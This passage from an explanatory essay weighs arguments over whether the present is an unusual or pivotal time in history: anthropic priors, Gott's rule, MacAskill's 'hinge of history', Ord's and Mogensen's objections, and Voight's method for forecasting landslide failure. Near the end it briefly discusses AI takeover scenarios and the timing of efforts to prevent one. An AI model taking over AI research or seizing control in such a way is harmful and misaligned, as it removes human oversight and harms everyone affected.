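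If the greatest playwright in history is equally likely to be anyone who has ever lived, a period with more people is more likely to contain that playwright. The Population Reference Bureau's *How many people have ever lived on earth* gives a total of 117 billion births. The roughly 8 billion people alive in 2022 were nearly 7 percent of that. The total is uncertain because nobody knows much about population sizes before the year 1. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* argues that the total is far too low, which would make the share of the living smaller. DeBoer cites the 7 percent to show that the living are a small minority, but it is about 200 times the share he gets from counting years.

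New weapons and new sources of energy depend on earlier discoveries, so for such events Alexander estimates how much of all progress happened in deBoer's lifetime. World output has tripled in that time, from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion, so two thirds of all growth in dollars happened while deBoer was alive. But Alexander thinks that raising a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than raising it from 10,000 to 10,100. He therefore uses the logarithm of output, which counts every doubling the same, and gets about 20 percent. For productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital, he gets 15 percent, judging by eye from a published paper.

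He settles on a prior of 15 percent that the most exciting technical advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. Changes as large as farming or industry have happened twice, so he doubles this to about 30 percent. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence must be to raise each prior to 50 percent.

| What the event falls evenly over | Share in one lifetime | Likelihood ratio needed |
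|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.033% | 3,000 |
| People | 7% | 13 |
| Progress | 15% | 5.7 |
| Progress, for a change that has happened twice | 30% | 2.3 |

Fairly ordinary evidence could persuade someone who starts from the bottom row, and almost nothing could persuade someone who starts from the top.

The figures for progress are less certain than they look because they depend on when the count begins. One tripling of output is 20 percent of all progress only if there have been five triplings, or growth by a factor of 243. Output would then have started at about $0.5 trillion a year. At an average income of $1,000 a year, that implies 500 million people, which puts the start around 1600. If the count starts with the first farmers, perhaps 4.5 million people at the same income, output has grown about 27,000-fold and the share of progress in deBoer's lifetime drops to 11 percent. Alexander allows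 for a factor of two or three from other choices, such as whether a lifetime includes the years still to come.

The 30 percent estimate is also based on only two past events and on the assumption that the next lifetime will bring as much progress as the last. But even if the estimate were five times too high, the correct figure would still be nearly 200 times as high as deBoer's prior.

Alexander tests deBoer's method on the past. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. If the closest call were equally likely to fall in any of the past 300,000 years, the chance of it falling in the last 41 would be about one in 7,300. His other example, climate change, is weaker because, as he admits, a warming about 130,000 years ago was larger, although it took several thousand years. He also chose both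 examples knowing when they had happened. But the nuclear example hardly needs statistics, since nuclear war was impossible for almost all of those 300,000 years.

### DeBoer's rejoinder

In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, however, deBoer argues that people are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones. If extraordinary years are rare, most years are ordinary, but most people may still not live in ordinary times, because more people may be alive during the extraordinary years. Eukaryote (2018), in *The funnel of human experience*, counted the total years lived by all people and found that people now alive account for about 15 percent of them. Marginal Revolution's *The funnel of human experience* (2018), which quotes the same count, reports that half of all human experience has taken place since 1309.

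DeBoer has a better point when he says that Alexander's count would have given people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s just as much reason to think their times extraordinary. That is probably true, at least roughly. But something with a 30 percent chance should fail to happen about seven times in ten, so a few generations that were wrong about this don't refute the prior. The objection does show that the count can't single out the 2020s. A forecaster needs evidence about that decade in particular to do so, and Alexander agrees. He writes that the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05 percent, but that anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number.

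The rest of deBoer's rejoinder concerns the slowdown in progress and relies on the economist Robert Gordon, whose book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* contrasts the century before 1970 with the decades since. An American who traveled in time from 1910 to 1960 would find most homes with plumbing, electric light, a refrigerator and a car, while one who traveled from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of the same things. DeBoer asks why progress that has already slowed this much should not slow further.

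His figures for infant deaths show how much the comparison between periods depends on the measure. About 15 percent of American children died in their first year in the 1910s, 2.6 percent in 1960 and 0.6 percent in 2010. The first fall saved about 12 children in every 100 and the second saved two, so the first was far more important to families. In relative terms the falls were similar, by a factor of nearly six and then by a factor of more than four. DeBoer uses the absolute falls, while Alexander would use the relative ones. Both measures are valid, but recent decades look about as eventful as the ones before only on the relative measure.

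The slowdown is a good argument against expecting exponential progress to continue forever. It is a weaker argument against the 15 percent figure, which comes from productivity data that already include the slow decades. If progress slows further, a future lifetime will contain a smaller share of progress, and the prior for that lifetime should be lower.

### Person-years before a critical date

The difference between counting years and counting people is largest near a critical date. Suppose population follows the hyperbola C / (time remaining). As the time remaining falls from 100 years to 50, the population doubles. The next halving, from 50 years to 25, takes half as long, but twice as many people are alive during it, so it contains the same number of person-years, as does every later halving.

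For any two moments, the person-years between them are the sum of C / (time remaining) over all the years in between. If the time remaining is s₁ at the first moment and s₂ at the second, this sum is

person-years = C × ln(s₁ / s₂)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula from 2,000 years before the critical date to 10 years before it. C is 200 billion person-years, close to its value for the real world, so the population grows from 100 million to 20 billion.

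| Time remaining | Length (years) | Share of the calendar | Person-years (billions) | Share of person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 1,000 years | 1,000 | 50% | 139 | 13% |
| 1,000 to 100 years | 900 | 45% | 461 | 43% |
| 100 to 10 years | 90 | 4.5% | 461 | 43% |

The last 90 years contain as much human life as the 900 years before them. A year of human life picked at random from the whole table has a 43 percent chance of falling within a century of the critical date, so by this count it is not unusual to live close to a break.

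But the table stops ten years before the critical date, so it leaves out everyone who lives after that. If the population instead leaves the curve at that point and stays at 20 billion for 1,000 years, this adds 20,000 billion person-years to the earlier total of about 1,060 billion. The 461 billion person-years in the 90 years before the break are then only about 2 percent of the new total. That is less than the 3 percent of calendar time those years cover, because more people are alive at any moment after the break than before it.

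| What follows the last ten-year mark | Share of person-years in the 90 years before it |
|---|---|
| Nobody lives any longer | 43% |
| 20 billion people for 100 years | 15% |
| 2 billion people for 1,000 years | 15% |
| 20 billion people for 1,000 years | 2% |
| 20 billion people for 10,000 years | 0.2% |

So the prior probability of living near a break depends on what one assumes will come afterwards. A large share of all people live near the break if it ends humanity or starts a long decline, but hardly anyone does if it leads to a long and populous future. The growth curve cannot show which assumption is right.

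Alexander notices this problem when he turns from inventions to the apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all the people who ever lived would have been alive to see it, which he compares with the chance of being born in North America. This share is different from the probability that the world ends tomorrow, and he says he does not know how to get from one to the other. If trillions of people are still to be born, the people alive today are a tiny fraction of the total.

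One way to get from one to the other uses the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were picked at random from all observers of a given class. Suppose someone considers only two of the futures in the table, the one that stops at the ten-year mark and the one with 20 billion people for 1,000 years, and thinks them equally likely. Living in the 90 years before the mark is about 20 times as probable in the first as in the second. By this rule, if they then learned that they lived in that period, they should become about 95 percent sure that humanity is about to end. Versions of this reasoning are called the doomsday argument.

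Many people doubt that anyone could learn so much about the future from a date of birth. One reply is the self-indication assumption, which Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, describe roughly as the idea that your existence is a reason to think there are more observers. The longer future contains about 20 times as many person-years, so on this assumption it starts with 20 times the weight. This cancels the evidence from the date of birth and returns the forecaster to 50 percent. Philosophers have not agreed on which assumption is right, so a prior that depends on either is a weak basis for dismissing a break or for expecting one.

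### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the best-known attempt to do without assumptions about what comes next. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he put the chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life at 50 percent. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would have passed and three times as much would remain, while at the end, three quarters would have passed and a third as much would remain. He therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50 percent chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

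Let t_p be the age of something and t_f the time it has left. The rule is

P(t_f ≥ Y × t_p) = 1 / (1 + Y)

for any positive number Y. It follows from a single assumption, that the moment of observation is equally likely to be anywhere in the total lifetime. The time left is at least Y times the age only if no more than 1 / (1 + Y) of the lifetime has passed, and a random moment has exactly that chance of coming early enough. With Y = 1, there is a 50 percent chance that something will last at least as long again. With 95 percent probability, the time left is between 1/39 and 39 times the age. For a human species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott (1993) defends the assumption on the ground that there are only a few special places and many nonspecial ones, so an observer is probably in a nonspecial one.

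The rule has a good record in large samples. On the day the 1993 paper appeared, 313 heads of state and government were in power. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that the 95 percent range was right in 295 of the 312 cases he could decide, or 94.6 percent.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves is unimpressed by such successes. He agrees that the rule works for something whose age you do not know, but argues that once you know the age, the forecast should depend on how long things of that kind usually last. For example, in an invented town, one shop that will last 10 years and one that will last 100 open every year, so at any time 10 short-lived and 100 long-lived shops are open. Half of these 110 shops are in the first half of their lives, as the rule requires. The rule also gives any shop of known age a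 50 percent chance of lasting that long again. But a 20-year-old shop must be one of the long-lived kind and is certain to last another 20 years, while a 60-year-old shop has no chance of lasting another 60.

Caves offered to bet on this point. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, six of them more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each of the six had a 50 percent chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 against each dog doing so, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Gott answers that the rule applies to a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. But a forecaster who asks about humanity, or about an era of growth, is also asking about one particular thing whose age is known.

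According to Caves, the rule still holds for a known age if the prior probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T², which amounts to having no idea whether the relevant time scale is minutes or millennia. He calls the rule the best bet when nobody can identify any time scale.

Monton and Kierland are more sympathetic. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been shooting for minutes and another for years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to continue for longer. They defend the core idea that, in many circumstances, greater age is a sign of a longer future. They also reply to Caves that Gott's prior may already refer to things that exist now. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), Monton and Roush called the argument self-refuting, but by 2005 Monton thought it mostly right in the absence of other information.

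Monton and Kierland still limit the scope of Gott's rule, which fails if other information is available or if the observer has come at a special time. Gott's example is a wedding. The guests came to see the marriage begin, so they would be foolish to predict that it will probably end within minutes. Monton and Kierland also find Gott's justification circular. He supports his choice of prior by pointing out that it agrees with the Copernican principle, but this argument can persuade only people who already accept the principle.

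The same circularity means that Gott's rule cannot refute someone who thinks a break is near, because it assumes that the present is a random moment in the current era, which that person denies. A sound growth curve with a near critical date is the kind of other information that overrides the rule. People are also more likely to wonder about an approaching break when growth is fast, so they may be asking at a special moment, like the wedding guests, rather than at a random one, like the tourist at the Berlin Wall.

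A forecaster who uses the rule anyway must decide when the current era began. Under the rule, the chance that the era ends within the next 25 years is 25 / (age + 25), with age in years. This is 9 percent if the era is industrial growth, which is about 250 years old. It is 0.2 percent if the era is farming, which is about 12,000 years old, and 0.01 percent if it is the human species. The rule can give a prior as low as deBoer's or nearly as high as Alexander's, depending on the starting point.

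Gott also answers people who think that the discoveries of our age make it special. Most people live in populous centuries, and people make many discoveries in those centuries, so living among great discoveries is no surprise. But he thinks any given person is very unlikely to live in the century of a discovery that guarantees humanity another billion years, because almost everyone would be born after it. This is the second table again, with the most populous future ruled out because it would make us too unusual. The argument does not count against a break after which few people are born.

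### Carter's coincidence

The physicist Brandon Carter (2010), in *Hominid evolution*, applies similar reasoning to the hyperbola of world population. He starts from the fact that the number of people alive is roughly the number of bits in the human genome, around ten billion. For most of the past the two numbers were far apart, because there were only millions of people. Carter suggests that the coincidence is an anthropic selection effect, meaning that we see it because of when observers like us exist.

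C links the two numbers. Carter puts it at 240 billion person-years, which is close to ten billion multiplied by the length of a human generation, about 20 years. On the hyperbola, the time remaining is C divided by the population. When the population reaches about ten billion, roughly one generation remains, and people cannot reproduce fast enough to stay on the curve. So the hyperbola has to end at about the point where the population matches the size of the genome. If the population then peaks and declines, a large share of all human life falls near that point, so it is unsurprising that we live there.

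Carter counts person-years with the same logarithm as above. He assumes that our species began with about a million people, so the population had grown by a factor of about 10,000, whose logarithm is roughly 10. This gives 2.4 trillion person-years, only about five times the number in the complete lives of the people alive in 2010. He infers that the future is unlikely to contain much more human life than the past, and that the population must fall within a century or so, perhaps gently or perhaps after an ecological catastrophe.

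That is a very strong conclusion, since ten billion people would add another 2.4 trillion person-years in just 240 years. Carter derives it from the self-sampling assumption, so anyone who prefers the self-indication assumption can reject the conclusion. The coincidence could also occur without a decline. If the population levels off near ten billion, it will stay close to the number of bits in the genome, and most people in history may observe the same match.

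The population has also not stayed on Carter's hyperbola, which has its critical date in 2040. That curve gives a population of more than 17 billion today, about twice the actual number. When Carter wrote that no significant deviation was yet clearly observable, the growth rate had already been falling for about 40 years.

### Growth that cannot last

We can show that the present is unusual in at least one respect without any of these counts. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* starts from ordinary exponential growth of 2 percent a year, which doubles output about every 35 years and has no critical date. People who have known only this kind of growth tend to think it is normal. After 8,200 years, it would multiply output by about 3 × 10⁷⁰.

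The whole galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. So each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky thinks this would require a transformation far beyond anything in history, though he does not call it strictly impossible. He also cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would equal the output of all the stars in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

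Economic output measures value, not quantity of matter, so people may find ways to get more value from the same atoms. But even if better technology made every atom a million times as productive, the improvement would sustain 2 percent growth for only about 700 years.

Karnofsky concludes that there can be at most about 80 more centuries of growth as fast as this one's. Growth could slow into stagnation, speed up until it meets the limits, or end in a collapse. If output doubled every year, it would reach the limits in about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, in about 20. DeBoer's doubts about continued growth fit stagnation quite well. Both men think the growth of the last two centuries will not continue indefinitely, but deBoer treats this as a reason to call the present ordinary.

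Growth at this rate could last far more than 80 centuries in total if civilization collapsed and grew back many times, as Karnofsky mentions in a footnote. Without such cycles, growth as fast as today's can fill fewer than 3 percent of all centuries, even on deBoer's modest estimate of 300,000 years for humanity.

This makes the present special for its rate of change, but it is little evidence of how close a break is. Growth at 2 percent might continue for thousands of years or stop within decades. If it were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in the first would be about 1.2 percent. A much higher estimate needs a reason to expect an early end, such as evidence that growth is already speeding up or running out.

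## Whether the moment before a break is also the most important one

Even if a break is close, people may be unable to do anything about it, like people in a valley once the foundations of the dam above them have gone. The present is especially important only if people alive now can change how the break turns out more than people at other times could.

Parfit called our time the hinge of history. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In a 2015 talk he added that humans may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, which could make this the most critical period in the history of the universe. According to MacAskill, Parfit's written work asserted the claim without arguing for it. The one reason he gave in the talk was that an asteroid or some other disaster could end human history as long as everyone lives on one planet.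 That reason has nothing to do with growth curves, since an asteroid is no more likely to hit when growth is fast.

MacAskill describes two more detailed views that would support Parfit. The "time of perils" view holds that people have technology that could wipe them out but not yet the wisdom to handle it. The "value lock-in" view holds that a new technology will soon allow whoever controls it to fix their values for the rest of history. Its best-known version, from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns AI that is more intelligent than humans. Both views predict a break, but MacAskill adds that a high risk of extinction would be of merely historical interest if nobody could reduce it.

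### What makes a time influential

MacAskill calls a time influential when people can expect to do a lot of good by spending resources directly instead of investing them. The definition is meant to help donors who care about the distant future decide whether to spend their money now or leave it to successors who share their values. At a real return of 5 percent, the money would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so waiting looks better unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

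On this definition, influence depends on what people could do, not what they do. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have steered him away from politics, was highly influential even if they did nothing. But people living just before the greatest break in history would have almost no influence if nobody foresaw it, like the hunter-gatherer who had no means of knowing.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests taking this to mean the top million. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, while MacAskill asks about people alive today. If the most influential time is still a century off, donors should save for it.

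### A prior of one in a hundred million

MacAskill bases his prior on the self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, your chance of being among the top m of n people in any respect is m/n. For example, before you know anything about yourself, the chance that you are one of the 1,000 strongest people in the United Kingdom is 1,000 in 66.4 million.

The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With only a billion people per century, that leaves room for 10,000 trillion more people, and settling other stars would allow far more. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million.

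Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 million to raise this prior probability to 10 percent. By comparison, MacAskill gives a ratio of around 3 for a good randomized trial whose result would arise by chance one time in twenty. The case for a hinge of history rests on informal arguments about events that have not happened yet, and he doesn't see why those arguments should count for more than such a trial.

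But a ratio of 10 million is easier to reach than it sounds, because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen such trials would be enough. A single observation can also be enough. When someone deals a shuffled pack of cards face up, you rightly believe the order you see, even though its prior probability was about 1 in 10⁶⁸.

### Fishiness

MacAskill also thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy", because poor reasoning would produce it quite often. He explains this with the same pack of cards. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs to the ace of the last suit, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but an unshuffled pack is much more likely to produce it.

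He gives several reasons to expect people to reason poorly about this. Current events are more vivid than past or future ones. People who want the world to take extinction risks seriously, himself included, have a motive to overstate them. People have also often misjudged which events matter. In the third century BCE, Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, urged his king to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, so the opportunity was real, but it was hardly the most important in 10,000 ages.

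MacAskill put numbers on this in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 forum post that grew into the chapter. He supposed that people at the true hinge would certainly have evidence for it, and that people in one out of a hundred other centuries would have evidence that looked equally good. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. He considered one in a hundred conservative. His list of times that must have seemed momentous includes the lives of Moses, the Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars. Eight such periods in about 35 centuries would give a ratio of only four or five.

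Put this way, fishiness is an estimate of how often people have such evidence when the claim is false, so it should vary with the evidence. Many generations have had prophets, wars and a sense of upheaval, but before the 20th century nobody had weapons that might destroy civilization in a day. An argument from nuclear arsenals is therefore more likely to have a high likelihood ratio than an argument from the feeling that everything is changing.

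### Averaging over short and long futures

The prior of one in a hundred million assumes that a vast number of people will live. Mogensen objects that this assumption changes the question, because Parfit's hinge of history is a time when human survival is uncertain. Under MacAskill's wording, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge would also know that humanity has an enormous future, and could stop worrying about extinction this century.

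Suppose humanity has N centuries left, including this one, and each is equally likely to be the most important of them. If N is known, the prior for this century is 1/N. If N is uncertain, the prior is the average of 1/N over its possible values, written E(1/N). Using 1/E(N) instead, which is 1 divided by the average number of centuries left, can give a very different result.

For example, suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of dying out at the end of this century and a 90 percent chance of lasting a million centuries.

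- The average length is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000,000, or about 900,000 centuries, and 1 divided by that is about 0.0001 percent.
- The average of 1/N is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000, or about 10 percent.

The second result is the correct prior. It is so much higher because the final century is automatically the most important of those remaining.

Several critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MacAskill published his post, made the same point by modelling survival century by century. Mogensen credits one of them, William Kiely. The table shows how much the prior depends on the assumed future.

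| Assumption about the future | Prior that this century is the most important one left |
|---|---|
| Exactly a million centuries | 0.0001% |
| Total computation equally likely to be of any order of magnitude, up to 10⁴⁴ times this century's | 1.0% |
| A 1 percent risk of extinction in every century | 4.7% |
| A 10 percent risk in this century, then none until the 1,000th | 10.1% |

In the third row, the prior is the 1 percent chance that this century is the last, plus half the chance that exactly two are left, plus a third of the chance that exactly three are left, and so on.

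The probabilities are lower for individual people. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, Mogensen's method gives each of them at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. That is about 13 orders of magnitude higher than the probability MacAskill gets for a future with a trillion trillion people.

MacAskill answered this in a March 2020 addition to his 2019 post. He says the claim that matters is that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. In the example, nearly all of the 10 percent comes from the case where the future is short and this century is the most influential because it has no competition. The chance that it is more influential than a million others is still only about one in a million.

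This answer works only if nobody can turn the short future into the long one. Suppose an effort made now could halve the 10 percent risk. It would add a 5 percent chance of a million centuries, or 50,000 centuries on average. In the example no comparable risk comes later, so nobody else will have such an opportunity. By MacAskill's definition, this century would then be the most influential one left, whichever future follows. Someone who accepts the risk, the means of reducing it and the safety afterwards can't also think there is only a one-in-a-million chance that this century matters most. MacAskill sees the conflict and resolves it the other way, saying that anyone who finds the hinge claim hard to believe must reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of AI.

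The self-indication assumption, which MacAskill accepts, does not bring back the low prior. In the example, its extra weight for longer futures lowers the prior to about one in 900,000, but only for someone who doesn't know which of the possible centuries they live in. Once they learn that they live in the first century, the extra weight cancels and the probability is 10 percent again.

### Ord's prior for early times

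Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, objected to the uniform prior in a comment under the 2019 post. Extinction and value lock-in can each happen only once, and either would prevent any later century from being decisive. Ord therefore thinks early centuries deserve more weight than late ones.

To show how much more, Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in n periods, and its rate could be anything, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next period. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which gives a chance of about 5 percent. His preferred variant of the rule gives 2.5 percent.

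MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd results elsewhere. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50 percent chance to being the strongest person ever, even if billions were sure to follow. If exactly three people will ever live, the rule gives the first a chance of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These add up to only 3/4, although one of the three must be the strongest. The result also depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. MacAskill adds in his chapter that Ord's rule would have placed the most influential people in the past. The rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event.

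Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also said his main point was only that the prior should decline over time. MacAskill agrees that early people deserve somewhat more weight, but thinks Ord's rule gives them far too much.

Ord and MacAskill disagree partly because they are estimating different things. Ord estimates the chance that a decisive event happens this century, and MacAskill estimates the chance that people living now have the most influence. An extinction that nobody could prevent would count for Ord but not for MacAskill. So even if Ord's 5 percent is the right prior for a break, the prior for importance must be lower unless people can always do something about such events.

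Ord's argument is stronger when applied to early times in general. If a hundred trillion people will ever live and about 100 billion have lived so far, we are among the first thousandth of humanity. Anyone who expects such a future has to accept that one-in-a-thousand coincidence, whether or not our time is important. If the million most influential people all belong to this early group, each member of the group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them, rather than the 1 in 100 million chance for someone picked at random from all of humanity.

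MacAskill grants that early people might have more influence. On a single planet, anyone can reach almost anyone else at once, while a message to the nearest star takes four years. The economy is also tiny compared with that of a civilization spread over many stars, so a given sum is a larger share of the total. He thinks these reasons should move people far from the prior. But humanity may stay close to Earth for tens of thousands of years, so the argument favors that whole period, not this century in particular.

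### Has influence been growing?

The inductive argument, which does not need a prior, is that if influence has grown because knowledge has grown, and knowledge will keep growing, people after us should be more influential than we are. MacAskill asks whether we would want a well-educated European of 1600 to spend money on doing good or to pass it on to us. We would want the money, because such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium, regarded slavery as natural, and could do nothing about any threat to human survival. MacAskill finds the comparison with 1920 or 1970 less clear but thinks the answer is the same, since the idea of a nuclear winter, for instance, dates only from the 1980s.

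Mogensen finds this surprising, because earlier people can affect everything later, while later people cannot affect the past. The conclusion depends on leaving out whatever earlier people achieved by investing, and he cannot tell how MacAskill separates investment from direct spending. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping the values of 1600 through religious institutions as direct spending. The natural definition of investment, using resources for the sake of the distant future, would cover nearly everything MacAskill wants donors to do.

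MacAskill's treatment of ignorance has a similar problem. He says that our probabilities determine how much good past people could have expected to do, yet he calls these people less influential because they knew so little. To fix this, Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have done, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then judging the result by our beliefs.

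Even with clear definitions, the trend may not help donors choose between spending directly and investing. Suppose a unit of resources spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1920 and 100 today, and that investing it would have done just as much good each time. Direct spending would be a hundred times as effective as in 1600, but donors today would still have no reason to prefer investing. To choose, they need to know how the difference between the two has changed, and MacAskill does not compare that difference across periods.

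The inductive argument also undermines the argument from the prior. Its premise is that we are more influential than the people before us. Under the self-sampling assumption, the prior chance of being among the million most influential of the 100 billion people so far is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill evidently thinks that ordinary historical knowledge can overcome a prior that low when we compare ourselves with past people. He would need to explain why evidence about the future could never do the same.

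### Where a critical date comes in

The self-sampling prior depends on how many people will ever live, and Mogensen's correction depends on how likely humanity is to die out early. Neither depends on the shape of a growth curve, so someone who rejects every critical date in the literature can still believe, as Parfit did, that we live at the hinge of history.

The inductive argument, by contrast, extends a trend. If influence is going to rise for another thousand years, the record from 1600 to today should show it rising. But the record would look the same if influence were going to rise until 2050 and then collapse because someone had locked in their values. MacAskill's induction depends on no such break being near, so it is a weak reply to someone with good evidence of one. A sound critical date might be part of that evidence, provided there was also reason to think the break would settle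 the future.

A critical date would also sharpen what MacAskill considers the best argument for the hinge claim, which is that growth is unusually fast. When technology advances quickly, people are more likely to come across an invention that decides the future. He reasons that growth this fast can't last, so anyone who gives a 10 percent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10 percent chance that it falls within our 10,000-year period. Spreading that 10 percent evenly over the period's hundred centuries gives this century 0.1 percent.

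Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that a critical date falls within this century, and thinks the period of fast growth would end there. If the date does fall in this century, the whole 10 percent goes to this century. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 10 percent plus 0.8 × 0.1 percent, or about 2 percent, twenty times as high as before. Given how poorly the population and output curves have done since the 1960s, 20 percent is probably too high. The 2019 post listed accelerating growth among the arguments for the hinge claim, but the chapter discusses only growth that is already fast.

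MacAskill has since moved closer to Parfit. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson reads MacAskill's 2022 book as claiming that the next century or so is the most important time in human history. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, MacAskill said he had been informally comparing the assumption that the present is nothing special with reasoning from the details of particular trends. He thought the second had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI, though he noted that forecasters with the best records did not share many of his views.

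His examples show that fast trends can continue for longer than skeptics expect, but not whether anyone can tell an important time from an unimportant one. He also called the next five to ten years "a special time" for a reason that doesn't depend on a critical date. Spending on AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

Other recent estimates are high but conditional, or concern something other than influence. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky gives at least a 25 percent chance that this century is the most important ever for all intelligent life in the galaxy, if people develop AI this century that can automate scientific and technological progress. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, from Forethought, where MacAskill works, estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about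 a third this century. This variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. If the estimate is right, at most two later centuries could each reduce the variance by as much. But variance also falls when chance settles the outcome, so it could fall by a third in a century when nobody had much influence over the future.

Even when people can influence what happens, they may have less influence just before the break than some years earlier. MacAskill makes this point about fast growth in general, because rapid change makes long-term plans unreliable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good an effort made now would do if AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each person can reduce the danger by more if the date is close, because fewer people are working on it and it is probably greater, but a later date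 leaves time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem.

By the note's rough estimates, a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if the break came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because an earlier break makes it more likely that a few people seize power. Someone who could lower the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point before 2035 would therefore have to lower it by up to 1.5 points before 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers could achieve this larger reduction, so their work probably does the most good if the break is only a few years away. Donors would probably do more good if it were closer to ten years away, and people trying to improve the world after the break would do the most good if it were more than ten years away.

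## How forecasts of a break have fared in eruptions, landslides, markets and ecosystems

Deciding when to act requires some idea of how far off the break is. There are few past forecasts of breaks in world history to check, but volcanoes erupt, slopes collapse and markets crash often enough for people to compare forecasts with what happened.

### A straight line to the day of failure

Voight (1988), in *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions*, related the rate of a warning signal to its acceleration. The rate, W, might be the distance a slope moves per day or the number of earthquakes under a volcano. The relation is

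dW/dt = A · W^α

where A and α are constants. This is the population equation from earlier, with W in place of N and α in place of 1 + d. In the most common form α is 2, so 1/W falls by A every day and reaches zero at the critical date.

The feedback arises because a crack shifts its load onto the rock around it, which then cracks sooner. No slope can move infinitely fast, so the formula has to fail eventually, as the population formula did. But a slope that keeps speeding up will come loose at some point, so the critical date has a physical meaning.

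Suppose surveyors measure a creeping slope three times.

| Day | Speed (mm per day) | 1/speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.083 |

In the first 15 days, 1/speed falls by half. At the same pace, it reaches zero after another 15 days, so the critical date is day 30. The measurement on day 25 lies on the same line. If the speed on day 15 were 10 percent too high or too low, a line through the first two measurements would give day 27.5 or day 34. The same error on day 25, with a line through the last two measurements, would give day 29.3 or day 30.9, so the forecast becomes precise only about five days before the critical date.

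### Fits to slopes and volcanoes that had already failed

Real slopes can follow this line closely. A hillside at Mud Creek in California collapsed in 2017, and *Multi-sensor remote sensing captures geometry and slow-to-fast sliding transition* fits its speed as proportional to 1 / (t_c − t)^p. The best fit had p = 1.02, and p = 1 would make the plot of inverse speed against time exactly straight. But the fit used the known date of the collapse for t_c.

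*Towards Landslide Predictions* examines how early the Vaiont landslide could have been forecast. The landslide fell into an Italian reservoir in 1963 and sent a wave over the dam that killed about 2,000 people. Voight's relation gives a good estimate of the collapse date from about 10 days beforehand, and a model of friction under the sliding rock does so from about 20 days beforehand. The friction model also classifies La Clapière, a moving slope in France, as stable, so movement alone does not mean a slope will collapse.

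A slope can also speed up for a reason that soon goes away. In June 2016, the 10-mile Slide in western Canada began moving faster than at any time since monitoring began, because workers were drilling holes for 253 piles meant to stabilize it. *Displacement of a landslide retaining wall* uses the inverse-speed method to calculate a time window for the slide's failure. The slide slowed as the work neared completion, and no catastrophic failure followed.

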